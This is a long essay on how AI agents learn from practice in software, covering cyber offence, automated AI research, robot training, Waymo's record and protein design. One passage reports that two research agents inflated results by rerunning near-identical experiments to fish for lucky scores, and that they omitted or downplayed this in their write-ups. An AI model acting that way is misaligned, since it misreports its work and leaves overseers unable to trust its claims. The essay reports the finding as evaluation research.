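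The gain in finding flaws is less clear. Serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, so much of the increase could come from more searching. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked tool for transferring data whose developers had reportedly already used other AI scanners.

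Even so, curl's developers said there were few false alarms, and Cloudflare, an internet company in Project Glasswing, said much the same. Epoch AI thinks this is partly because Mythos Preview can check whether a suspected flaw is real by writing a working exploit, rather than guessing from the code alone.

None of this shows whether Mythos Preview acquired its skill by practising on security puzzles or carried it over from ordinary programming.

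Attackers have also begun to use agents. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked increase since September in attacks using autonomous tools built for security testing. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, intruders got into organisations' systems and disrupted their work without exploiting any new kind of flaw. The tools look for systems exposed to the internet and try weak passwords, finding in minutes weaknesses that might have gone unnoticed for years. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* adds that the attackers use cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models.

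The NCSC had predicted something close to this. ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* quotes the NCSC's 2025 forecast that AI would increase the volume and impact of intrusions up to 2027 by improving existing methods, not by creating new ones. Those methods were already enough to cause serious harm. In the year to August 2026, before the rise, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks and classed 80 as nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of a valid account.

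The attacks are consistent with the results from ranges, where agents do well against weakly defended networks with known flaws. Many real networks are like that, so the lack of defenders in ranges is more realistic than it first appears. Attackers also have little reason to try new methods while easy targets remain.

The field record provides less evidence of what the strongest models could do to a well-defended network, because Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview and the attackers that the NCSC describes mostly had cheaper models. In mid-2026, AISI found that the best open models performed about as well on security tasks as frontier models released four to seven months earlier, though it cautions that the gap may differ for jumps as large as those of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The record also lacks successful intrusions that nobody has noticed, which are the kind a more skilful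 attacker would be most likely to achieve.

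## AI research as a field that agents can practise in software

Many scenarios of AI catastrophe include a stage at which AI systems take over AI research and each generation of models helps build the next, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The interaction bottleneck might slow this stage less than most others, because AI research acts on programs and chips. A researcher can test an idea by training a model and checking its score, without waiting for a patient to recover or a motor to wear out.

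AI research involves many kinds of work. Epoch AI listed more than sixty tasks that contribute to it and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Agents can practise some kinds of research work with few resources, while others take a lot of resources to try or are hard to grade.

### From experiment to environment

In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*, Greenblatt describes research tasks that fit in a container and that a program can score. In a simple one, the agent gets eight NVIDIA H100 chips and a program that trains a language model about the size of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The agent may change the model's design or training method. Its goal is to reach a fixed loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, as quickly as possible. Researchers already compete at a version of this task called the nanoGPT speedrun.

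Suppose the original program takes 40 minutes to reach the target loss, and the agent has eight hours to halve that time. Four rollouts end with programs that take 40, 36, 32 and 28 minutes. A pass-or-fail grader would fail all four, so the model would learn nothing from them. If the score is the number of minutes saved, GRPO gives the rollouts weights of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34.

Greenblatt thinks this makes AI research easier to train on than mathematics in some ways, because it is often hard to tell how close an unfinished proof is to success. Machine learning improvements also tend to add up without interfering with each other, so an agent can keep collecting them.

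These tasks need protection against cheating. Bespoke Labs puts the agent and the grader in separate containers, blocks internet access, and uses hidden test data. Some apparent gains disappear on the hidden data.

Luck can also produce a false gain. Two training runs with the same settings usually end with slightly different scores because they start from different random numbers. If an agent makes a useless change, runs it ten times and reports the best result, that result will be, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical run. The grader can check the gain by rerunning the final program with new random numbers, but every rerun uses more chip time.

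### What an experiment costs

A small training run does well on most of the five conditions. It takes minutes or hours, it can be reset, and a program can score it. The number of parallel copies depends on how many chips the developer can spare. Fidelity is less certain, because a change that helps a GPT-2-sized model may not help one thousands of times larger, and finding out requires a larger run.

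OpenRSI, a project that turns open model-development work into environments for research agents, publishes the chip time for three larger tasks. The table adds a small run for comparison and assumes that an hour on one H100 costs $2:

| Task | H100-hours per run | Cost per run | Cost of eight runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small run on eight chips for an hour | 8 | $16 | $128 |
| Image generator trained on 10 million images | 5,815 | $11,600 | $93,000 |
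| Language models of up to 2.5 billion parameters | 18,432 | $36,900 | $295,000 |
| RL on a 122-billion-parameter model | 20,864 | $41,700 | $334,000 |

Erdil and colleagues estimated that a coding rollout costs $7.50, the highest of the estimates above. A developer could afford millions of rollouts at that price, but few would pay $334,000 for a group of eight attempts at one task.

Frontier models take far more compute to train. Greenblatt estimates that Anthropic's Mythos used a little over a thousand times as much training compute as GPT-3, which implies more than 3 × 10²⁶ operations. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, one H100 would need about 200 million hours, and 100,000 of them would need almost three months. An agent can't learn to make decisions about such runs by trying thousands of them.

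Some of the most valuable research also takes a long time to validate. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Greenblatt, gives the example of scaling laws, formulas that predict how a model improves with more parameters, data and compute. Someone had to think to look for them, train models of many sizes, then use the results to plan a much larger training run. Patel sees this as a longer and more expensive loop than lowering the loss of one small model.

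Greenblatt replied that machine learning depends less on deep ideas than mathematics does, and that scaling laws are easy to explain once somebody has found them. He thinks agents mainly lack good intuition about which experiments will work and how to set them up. He expects practice on small tasks to transfer fairly, but not amazingly, well to the rest of AI research. He accepts that compute helps a great deal, because a researcher who can run many large experiments may succeed even with some of the settings wrong.

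### Rediscovering a human method

Agents have already beaten people at some research tasks that are scored automatically. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including the nanoGPT speedrun and a project in which agents found better ways to train a strong model using a weaker model's supervision.

Inventing a new method is harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which two agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to develop a new technique for improving a model after pretraining. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method developed by humans in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

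GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain over a strong existing baseline when the methods were compared after similar amounts of training time. A more generous count gives Sol 35%, but it doesn't adjust for how much Sol's method slowed training. Sol's gain seems to have come from older methods it already had access to. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both agents inflated their results by repeating nearly identical runs and benefiting from random variation. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A company that used these agents would need people to check every claimed improvement.

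GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out later and had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but neither matched SDPO's score. Astra got the best score of any agent by rebuilding part of the method. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments. This fits Greenblatt's view that getting the details right is often the hard part of a breakthrough.

The test covers only one human method, so another might have been easier to match. Kirgis and colleagues report that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which may have lowered its score. Owen and Bye stress that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have. In *ResearchGym*, a benchmark from February 2026, an agent based on GPT-5 beat the baseline it was given in only one of 15 runs.

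### Research questions without a score

Kirgis and colleagues studied research that no program could grade. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

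The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question about the engineering beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents' research judgement was much worse. The agent working on tables considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. It had about 110 hours left but never tried a fundamentally different approach. Instead, it wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had looked for could not work. The reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

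When the researchers repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it made the opposite budgeting mistake and spent its $3,000 in just over two days. Its experiments were also too small and it found nothing new, though it did test its ideas on a real dataset.

Practice might improve an agent's sense of when to give up on an idea or how to plan a week's work. But it would be slow, because every attempt takes days. At $3,000 per attempt, a group of eight attempts would cost $24,000, not counting the experiments. Shorter tasks may not help enough, since agents on *InnovatorBench*, a set of 20 language-model research tasks, needed more than 11 hours to reach their best results.

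Grading is another problem. The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could drive fast progress through RL. However, both papers were poor, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewer would recognise a good one, and a reviewer that rejects everything would be useless for training.

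People are not very reliable graders of research either. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees judge the same submissions, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. Kirgis and colleagues avoided some of this noise by using experts who had spent months on the same question, but those experts knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the core team had also publicly argued that runaway self-improvement is unlikely soon. The team published the reviews and most of the records so that others could check its interpretation.

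### What AI companies' records show

Inside companies, agents work with human researchers who can supply the missing judgement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

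The main evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with wide uncertainty. At that share, if the overall rate doubled, AI help alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

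Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster too.

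The estimate also warrants caution because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate general progress, and because the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR's staff disagreed about parts of the evidence, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. But the estimate could also be too low if agents automate more of the research.

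METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small experiment on how much a better model helps people. Participants were randomly assigned to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and had eight hours to make the same training program run faster. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes it easier to credit the difference to the model, but the task had a clear score and was chosen in advance, so the result may not apply to more open-ended research.

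According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of model capability had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

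In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. This appears to conflict with the October report, but Kavukcuoglu may have been referring to newer work or using the term broadly to include AI that assists human researchers. One executive's opinion is also weaker evidence than a measured trend.

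### How the findings fit together

Agents that fail when working alone could still speed up work at Anthropic, where researchers use AI mainly as an assistant. A person can choose the question, notice that an experiment is too small, and leave the coding to an agent. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Anthropic's researchers also had access to unreleased models that outside testers didn't have.

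Assistance can make individual tasks much faster without speeding up the whole company by nearly as much. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Anthropic employees guessed in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers these answers very weak evidence. Even if AI made 55% of the company's research work 12 times as fast, research overall would be only about twice as fast, because the other 45% would take as long as before. If that 55% took no time at all, the overall speed-up would still be only about 2.2 times.

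OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottleneck in its own research too. A commenter on an essay by METR's Thomas Kwa points out that cheaper code lets a company test more product ideas but does not make good ones more common. DeepMind's October report is what one would expect if writing code had not been limiting its progress. Companies with different bottlenecks can benefit differently from similar models.

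As agents take over more of the labour, compute may become the main limit on AI research. A company with 100,000 H100s for research can complete about 115 runs a day of the largest kind in OpenRSI's table, whether people or agents design them. More agents would raise that number only if they made each run use less compute, though they might choose better experiments. Running the agents also takes compute. In a passage quoted in Zvi's *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, OpenAI says the share of its research compute used to run internal coding models grew a hundredfold in six months.

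Nobody has measured well how far better ideas can make up for a shortage of compute. Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate about AI researchers accelerating progress rests on weak data, and that experiments would be the best way to get better evidence. METR saw no sign at Anthropic of a shortage of compute, data or new algorithms that would halt further gains over the next 12 months. But METR has little confidence in that conclusion, having changed its mind several times during the assessment, and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, as Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

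## From simulator to robot and road

Robots and driverless cars test simulated practice most directly, because they have to apply what they learned to real objects and roads. Walking and flying skills transfer well from simulators, but object-handling skills transfer much less reliably. The leading household robots have therefore learned mostly from recordings of people and real machines.

### Domain randomisation and OpenAI's robot hand

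No simulator gets every weight, delay and friction force exactly right, and an agent that practises in a single, slightly wrong simulation may learn movements that work only in that simulation. Domain randomisation varies these quantities, and the appearance of the scene, between attempts. A robot that has learned in simulation to turn light and heavy cubes, with quick and sluggish motors, has a good chance of turning a real cube, because the real cube and motors probably fall within the range it practised on.

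*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes the classic case, a five-fingered robot hand that OpenAI trained entirely in simulation. An ordinary program worked out which faces to turn, and the hand had to turn them without dropping the cube. By the end of training, the simulated cube's width varied from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres, its mass from 36 to 158 grams, and gravity from about 60% to 140% of its real strength.

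OpenAI's engineers had set such ranges manually in earlier work, but this time a program widened them automatically. It began with a single simulated hand, based on measurements of the real one. It then repeatedly moved one quantity to the edge of its current range and tested the agent there. The program extended the range if the agent did well and narrowed it if the agent did badly.

Varying the cube's appearance during training cut a vision model's error in judging the cube's orientation from about 129° to 7.8° on real images. In simulation, the error rose from about 4° to 6.5°.

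The agent also had a memory, which let it adjust to the particular cube it was holding. In simulated tests, its first flip of the cube took about 5.6 seconds and later ones about 4. The researchers could eventually tell from its memory, with over 80% accuracy, whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Like the agents that Lampinen and colleagues trained, it had learned how to get the information it needed.

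The agent accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience over several months, on 64 graphics chips and 920 other machines. Akkaya and colleagues then gave each version ten trials on the real hand:

| Training in simulation | How the hand sensed the cube's faces | Half a scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|
| About two weeks, ranges set by hand | Sensors inside the cube | 0% | 0% |
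| About two weeks, automatic ranges | Sensors inside the cube | 0% | 0% |
| Several months, automatic ranges | Sensors inside the cube | 60% | 20% |
| Several months, automatic ranges | Cameras only | 20% | 0% |

The best result on a full scramble is two successes in ten attempts. Solving a full scramble takes 43 moves, counting turns and flips, so even that success rate requires the hand to get more than 96% of its moves right.

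A simpler task, turning a plain block to a new position up to 50 times in a row, shows the sim-to-real gap more clearly. An agent with hand-set ranges averaged 42.5 turns in simulation and 2.7 on the real hand. The best agent with automatic ranges averaged 46.7 and 32.0. Akkaya and colleagues also retested an agent from their previous project. Its average on the real hand had fallen from 18.8 turns to 4.0, presumably because they had modified the hand in the meantime. This supports Sutton's point about worn motors, since even a small change to a machine can undo what an agent learned about it.

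### Contact, touch and grading

Simulation works well for robots that fly, walk or even do backflips, but is "notoriously unreliable" for handling objects, according to Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025). He attributes the difference to contact. When a gripper holds a glass, the result depends on exactly where their surfaces meet, how much each one bends, and friction from bumps too small to see. An error of less than a millimetre can determine whether the robot carries the glass or drops it.

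A racing drone, by contrast, touches only air, and its motion depends mainly on a few quantities, such as mass, thrust, drag and delay, all of which a simulator can vary. A walking robot touches the ground at a few points, and it can often correct a bad step with the next one.

Soft, sticky and cluttered objects are harder to simulate. A shirt can fold in many ways, and each fold changes how the next one forms. In a full drawer, moving one object shifts the others. Domain randomisation only varies the numbers in a simulator's equations, so it can't add effects that the equations leave out. The Rubik's cube was an intermediate case because it has many moving parts, but they are rigid. Some of the skill transferred even though the researchers had only roughly matched the simulated cube to a real one.

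Touch is also difficult to simulate. *DexMani* (2026) describes a robot hand that could rotate real objects after training only in simulation. The developers added noise to the simulated force readings and then reduced each one to "contact" or "no contact", as they did with the real readings. This makes simulated and real readings easier to match, but it discards how hard a finger is pressing, which a robot would need to know to pick up a ripe tomato.

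Simulators have a large advantage in grading an agent's attempts. In *DeXtreme* (2022), a simulated hand learned to turn a cube. The simulator always had the cube's exact position, so it could reward every small movement towards the goal and give a bonus of 250 points for reaching it. In the real world, a walking robot can detect a fall with its own sensors, but somebody has to judge whether a shirt is neatly folded.

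### The 100,000-year data gap

If simulators can't teach robots to handle objects, the robots need real data. Goldberg estimates that a person would take about 100,000 years to read and view everything used to train a large model of text and images. In August 2025, the largest dataset from robots remotely controlled by people held about one year of recordings and had taken a little under a year to collect. At that rate, collecting 100,000 years of robot data would take about 100,000 years.

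The estimate assumes that robots need as much data as language models do, that an hour of robot movement teaches no more than an hour of reading, and that nobody speeds up the collection. It counts only recordings that pair video with the robot's motor commands. Goldberg does not expect the wait to be that long. He wants companies to combine machine learning with conventional engineering, so that robots can start doing useful work and collect data as they go. He has a stake in this approach as a co-founder of Ambi Robotics, whose machines gathered 22 years of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. But sorting packages provides much less variety than a general-purpose robot would need.

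Data collection has already sped up. In July 2026, Xiaomi (2026) announced a robot model trained on 100,000 hours of recorded handling, or more than 11 years. By Goldberg's measure, this reduced the gap from 100,000-fold to about 9,000-fold in under a year, although most of the recordings did not come from robots.

Robot models also start with knowledge from earlier training. π0.7, from the American startup Physical Intelligence, is built on Google's pretrained Gemma 3. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes how a robot running the model can follow instructions in unfamiliar kitchens. This requires knowledge of what a fridge or an air fryer is, so some of the 100,000 years of reading carries over to the robot.

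*GE-Act 2.0* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much more robot data might be necessary. On one robot, success at unfamiliar handling tasks rose from 17.1% after training on 300 hours of data to 27.3% after 5,000 hours and 44.1% after 30,000. If each tenfold increase in data kept adding the average number of percentage points seen across that range, a model would need about 75 million hours, or 8,600 years, to reach 90%. At the faster rate seen between 5,000 and 30,000 hours, it would need about 4 million hours, or 460 years. Both figures are far below 100,000 years, but neither is a forecast, because success can't keep rising at a constant rate forever and the experiment did not hold computing power constant.

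### Robot models in 2026

Most of Xiaomi's recordings come from people using hand-held grippers, which are much cheaper to move than robots. These recordings cover more than 1,700 settings, including homes, shops and factories. Xiaomi added over 7,200 hours from its own robots in real homes, about 7% of the combined total. With fewer than ten hours of demonstrations per task, Xiaomi's model succeeded in 75% of attempts at jobs such as refilling a printer and loading laundry, according to ETV Bharat's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026). Physical Intelligence's older π0.5 succeeded in 40%.

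The American company Figure ran the largest of these tests in unfamiliar homes. In September 2026, its humanoid robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes not used in their training. They completed 237 of 420 blind-scored trials, or 56%, as 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026) reports. An otherwise comparable model that had not first trained on Index, Figure's dataset of human behaviour, completed 9%. The robots had practised the same three tasks elsewhere, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, so only the homes and objects were new to them.

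Figure's comparison weakens the case for the strict version of the interaction bottleneck, because recordings of human behaviour are passive data yet account for most of the robots' success. It also counts against Goldberg's view that videos of people are too imprecise to teach robots, though Figure collected its own dataset rather than relying on YouTube. The robots still fail at 44% of their chores, which is too many for them to be of much use in a household.

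Physical Intelligence trained π0.7 on a wider mix of data: demonstrations on many kinds of robot, videos of people, failed attempts, and attempts by earlier RL-trained models. Labels gave the speed and quality of each attempt, so the model could learn from the failures without copying them. It folded T-shirts on a type of robot for which it had no laundry training data, and did as well as expert human operators did on their first attempts with that robot.

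Reinforcement learning on real robots needs far fewer attempts than it once did. QT-Opt, an early system, learned to grasp objects from over 580,000 real grasps, according to *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026). In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used 300 attempts per round to improve a robot's folding of T-shirts and shorts. Their robots had already learned to fold from demonstrations, and the model had trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations in total.

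In each round, the robots attempt the task and people mark every attempt as a success or a failure. For some tasks, an operator also takes over to correct mistakes. A second model learns from these results to predict how close a robot is to finishing. If an action leaves the robot closer than the second model had predicted, the program labels it good. The robot's model then trains on all the actions, good and bad, with their labels. When the robot goes back to work, its instructions always specify a good action.

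Four robots shared the 300 shirt-folding attempts. If every attempt took the full 200 seconds allowed, each robot worked for about four hours, not counting the time to reset the table. After two rounds, the robots folded 50% more items per hour. On the hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping.

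Most robot RL has improved one task at a time. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) trained a model on many simulated tasks at once, and it also got better at tasks it had not practised. The improvement grew with the number and variety of training tasks. It was much larger when a second model judged the robot's actions than when the robot only imitated its own successes. Transfer between physical tasks therefore seems to follow a similar pattern to transfer between software tasks, though these tests used no real robots.

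### Waymo on city streets

Driving has the longest record. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) points out that cars, unlike most other robots, were useful before they could operate autonomously, so people generated data by driving them every day.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At an average of 20 miles per hour, that would be about 1,500 years of nonstop driving. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 Waymo estimates for human drivers in the same areas. These figures cover only real driving, so they don't measure how much practice in simulators contributed to the cars' safety.

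Waymo calculated the 82% itself, but an independent study came close to it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in four cities. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people usually report to the police, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), and 81% fewer injury crashes, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026).

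### Construction zones on freeways

Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, where the company began offering driverless rides in November 2025. Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master". Most of a freeway trip is simple, but collisions are more severe, and roadworks and police activity look different from those on city streets.

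Waymo paused its freeway rides in May 2026 and issued a recall in June, after its cars had entered closed work zones more than a dozen times, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). It resumed the rides in July with new software, but on 5 November three of its cars drove into an active construction zone near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco.

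California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November after incidents in construction zones, and the company suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles noted that they happened despite the corrections Waymo made after May, as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports.

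These failures are consistent with Waymo's low crash rate, because a driver can be very safe on average and still handle an unusual situation badly. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reported that Waymo's crashes per million miles were still falling. Waymo's cars have also recently mishandled other unusual situations, passing stopped school buses and driving into flooded streets.

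### What fleets can speed up

Simulated handling does well on four of the five conditions of cheap experience but fails on fidelity. What a robot learns by practising in the real world holds there, but each attempt runs at ordinary speed, and someone has to reset and grade it. *X2Real* (2026) notes that the number of robots and test sites limits how many versions of a model developers can compare. Amin and colleagues still relied on people to judge attempts, correct mistakes and put the laundry back.

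A fleet makes up for slow attempts by running many at once. Waymo says it now drives more than 4 million miles a week. At 20 miles per hour, that is 200,000 hours, twice the length of all the handgripper recordings that Xiaomi collected. If a hazard appears once every million miles, a person who drives 13,000 miles a year would meet it about once in 77 years, while Waymo's fleet would meet it about four times a week.

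Having many robots is not enough if they all do the same thing. Five million industrial robots were at work in 2025, but Goldberg says companies save little of their data, partly because most of these machines repeat the same few movements. One of Figure's earlier humanoids spent about 1,250 hours at a BMW plant and moved more than 90,000 metal parts, but it was practicing a narrow job. Robots in homes would encounter more variety. The company 1X is taking orders for a $20,000 household robot whose owners can have a remote expert supervise unfamiliar tasks. Those sessions could provide the kind of corrections that Amin and colleagues used, if owners allow the company to record them.

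Fleets help much less with resets. A robot that drops a towel can pick it up, but nobody can undo a collision with a road worker, so regulators may stop the practice before an accident happens. Waymo's driverless cars can't return to California's freeways until the company shows it has fixed the problem, though it can continue testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

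## Laboratory science and medicine, where each experiment takes time

Developing a drug takes three kinds of work. Scientists design the drug, make and test it in a laboratory using skills that are hard to write down, and then give it to patients and wait to find out whether it is safe and works. An agent can practise the design work in software and do some of the laboratory work through robots, but it can't shorten the time patients take to respond to the drug.

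### Practising on old experiments

Some past experiments contain enough data to serve as a practice environment. In a CRISPR screen, researchers alter thousands of genes, each in different cells, and look for "hits", the genes that affect a trait such as growth. Testing every gene is often too expensive, so the order matters. *Biology-in-the-loop* (Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,389 past screens and replayed them. A model picks 100 genes, looks up the recorded results and picks the next 100, for ten rounds. The team trained it partly with GRPO, and rewarded it only for hits beyond those that a model without access to the results would have found.

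They then tested the system on 20 newer screens. A language model chose the genes for the first three rounds, using biology it had learned from text, and the trained model took over once there were results to learn from. Together, the two models found 27.7% of the hits after about 5% of the genes had been tested, 5.67 times as many as random choices would have found.

Unlike most recordings, the results of genetic screens can stand in for an environment, because altering one gene in one group of cells doesn't change the result for another gene in another group. The results therefore hold in whatever order the model selects them. But this only works for screens that somebody has already run.

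### Proteins designed by GPT-6

A newly designed protein has no recorded results, so somebody has to make it to test it. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 had designed minibinders, small proteins that attach to a chosen spot on a target. GPT-6.2 wrote code to generate their shapes, according to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026). A specialised model then proposed chains of amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) that should fold into those shapes. Other specialised models helped choose which candidates to make.

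OpenAI's partner Onava tested 322 candidates against five targets, and 35 (10.9%) bound. One target accounted for 18 of these and another for only one. OpenAI acknowledges that an earlier study of RFdiffusion, a specialised model, reported higher rates, though such rates depend on how strictly researchers filter the designs and what they count as binding.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* says the models can also produce sequences without specialised help. In a test with three new shapes, 14 of 107 proteins bound. Two of the sequences for one shape differed at 44 positions and both showed signs of binding, which OpenAI takes as evidence that the model isn't just repeating memorised proteins. Some scientists still suspect that it partly reproduces its training data, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*. Redesigning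 a working antibody was easier, and 128 of 182 redesigned versions could still bind.

Even an 11% success rate saves a great deal of bench work. If designs succeed independently at that rate, a laboratory that tests 20 has about a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds. But only laboratory tests showed that the other 287 candidates did not bind, although specialised software had helped select them. OpenAI wrote in an earlier post, *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, that computer tests of protein models are "often of limited value" because better scores may not mean greater usefulness. An agent that practised only against such software could learn to design proteins that score well but don't work.

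Binding is also only a first step. A protein can attach to its target without changing the target's activity, as Kasanmascheff points out in *OpenAI: GPT-6.2 AI Helped Design Proteins That Bound to Targets*. Five of the designs bound PD-L1, a protein that some cancers use to evade the immune system. To become a drug, one of them would have to block PD-L1, leave other proteins alone, remain stable in the body and help patients, none of which OpenAI has shown.

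### When a model can replace an experiment

The best-known model that replaces an experiment is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. It learned from structures in the Protein Data Bank, which laboratories had measured over decades. The database held about 170,000 samples, according to Kourabi and Patel. Because the task is the same for every protein and the shape depends mostly on the sequence, a model can apply what it learned from measured proteins to new ones.

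When few past results are available, a program can sometimes calculate answers from physics. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sends candidate molecules to a quantum chemistry program, which calculates their properties from the behaviour of their electrons. This works for small systems whose equations are known, but the calculation grows quickly with the size of the system and is too large for anything like a living cell.

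Toxicity is hard to predict by either method. A drug might harm the liver only after the body has converted it into something else, and only in patients who also take another medicine. Nobody can solve the equations for all of that, and no public collection of human results is comparable to the Protein Data Bank. Drug companies have large private datasets, which could help.

Larger protein models do not remove this limit. In May 2026 the research institute Biohub released a system with 1.1 billion predicted protein structures. Axios' *Zuckerberg's Biohub unveils AI "world model" of proteins* (2026) reports Biohub's claim that it can compress years of protein research into hours or days. That may be true of questions about a protein's shape, but a predicted structure is not a new measurement and doesn't show how a patient will react to the protein.

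### Novices at the bench

Bench work depends partly on tacit skill, such as recognizing healthy cells by sight or handling a pipette by feel. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* tested whether a chatbot can make up for lacking that skill. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete a biology workflow without human guidance. One motive for the trial was concern that AI could help novices make dangerous organisms, a step in some catastrophe scenarios.

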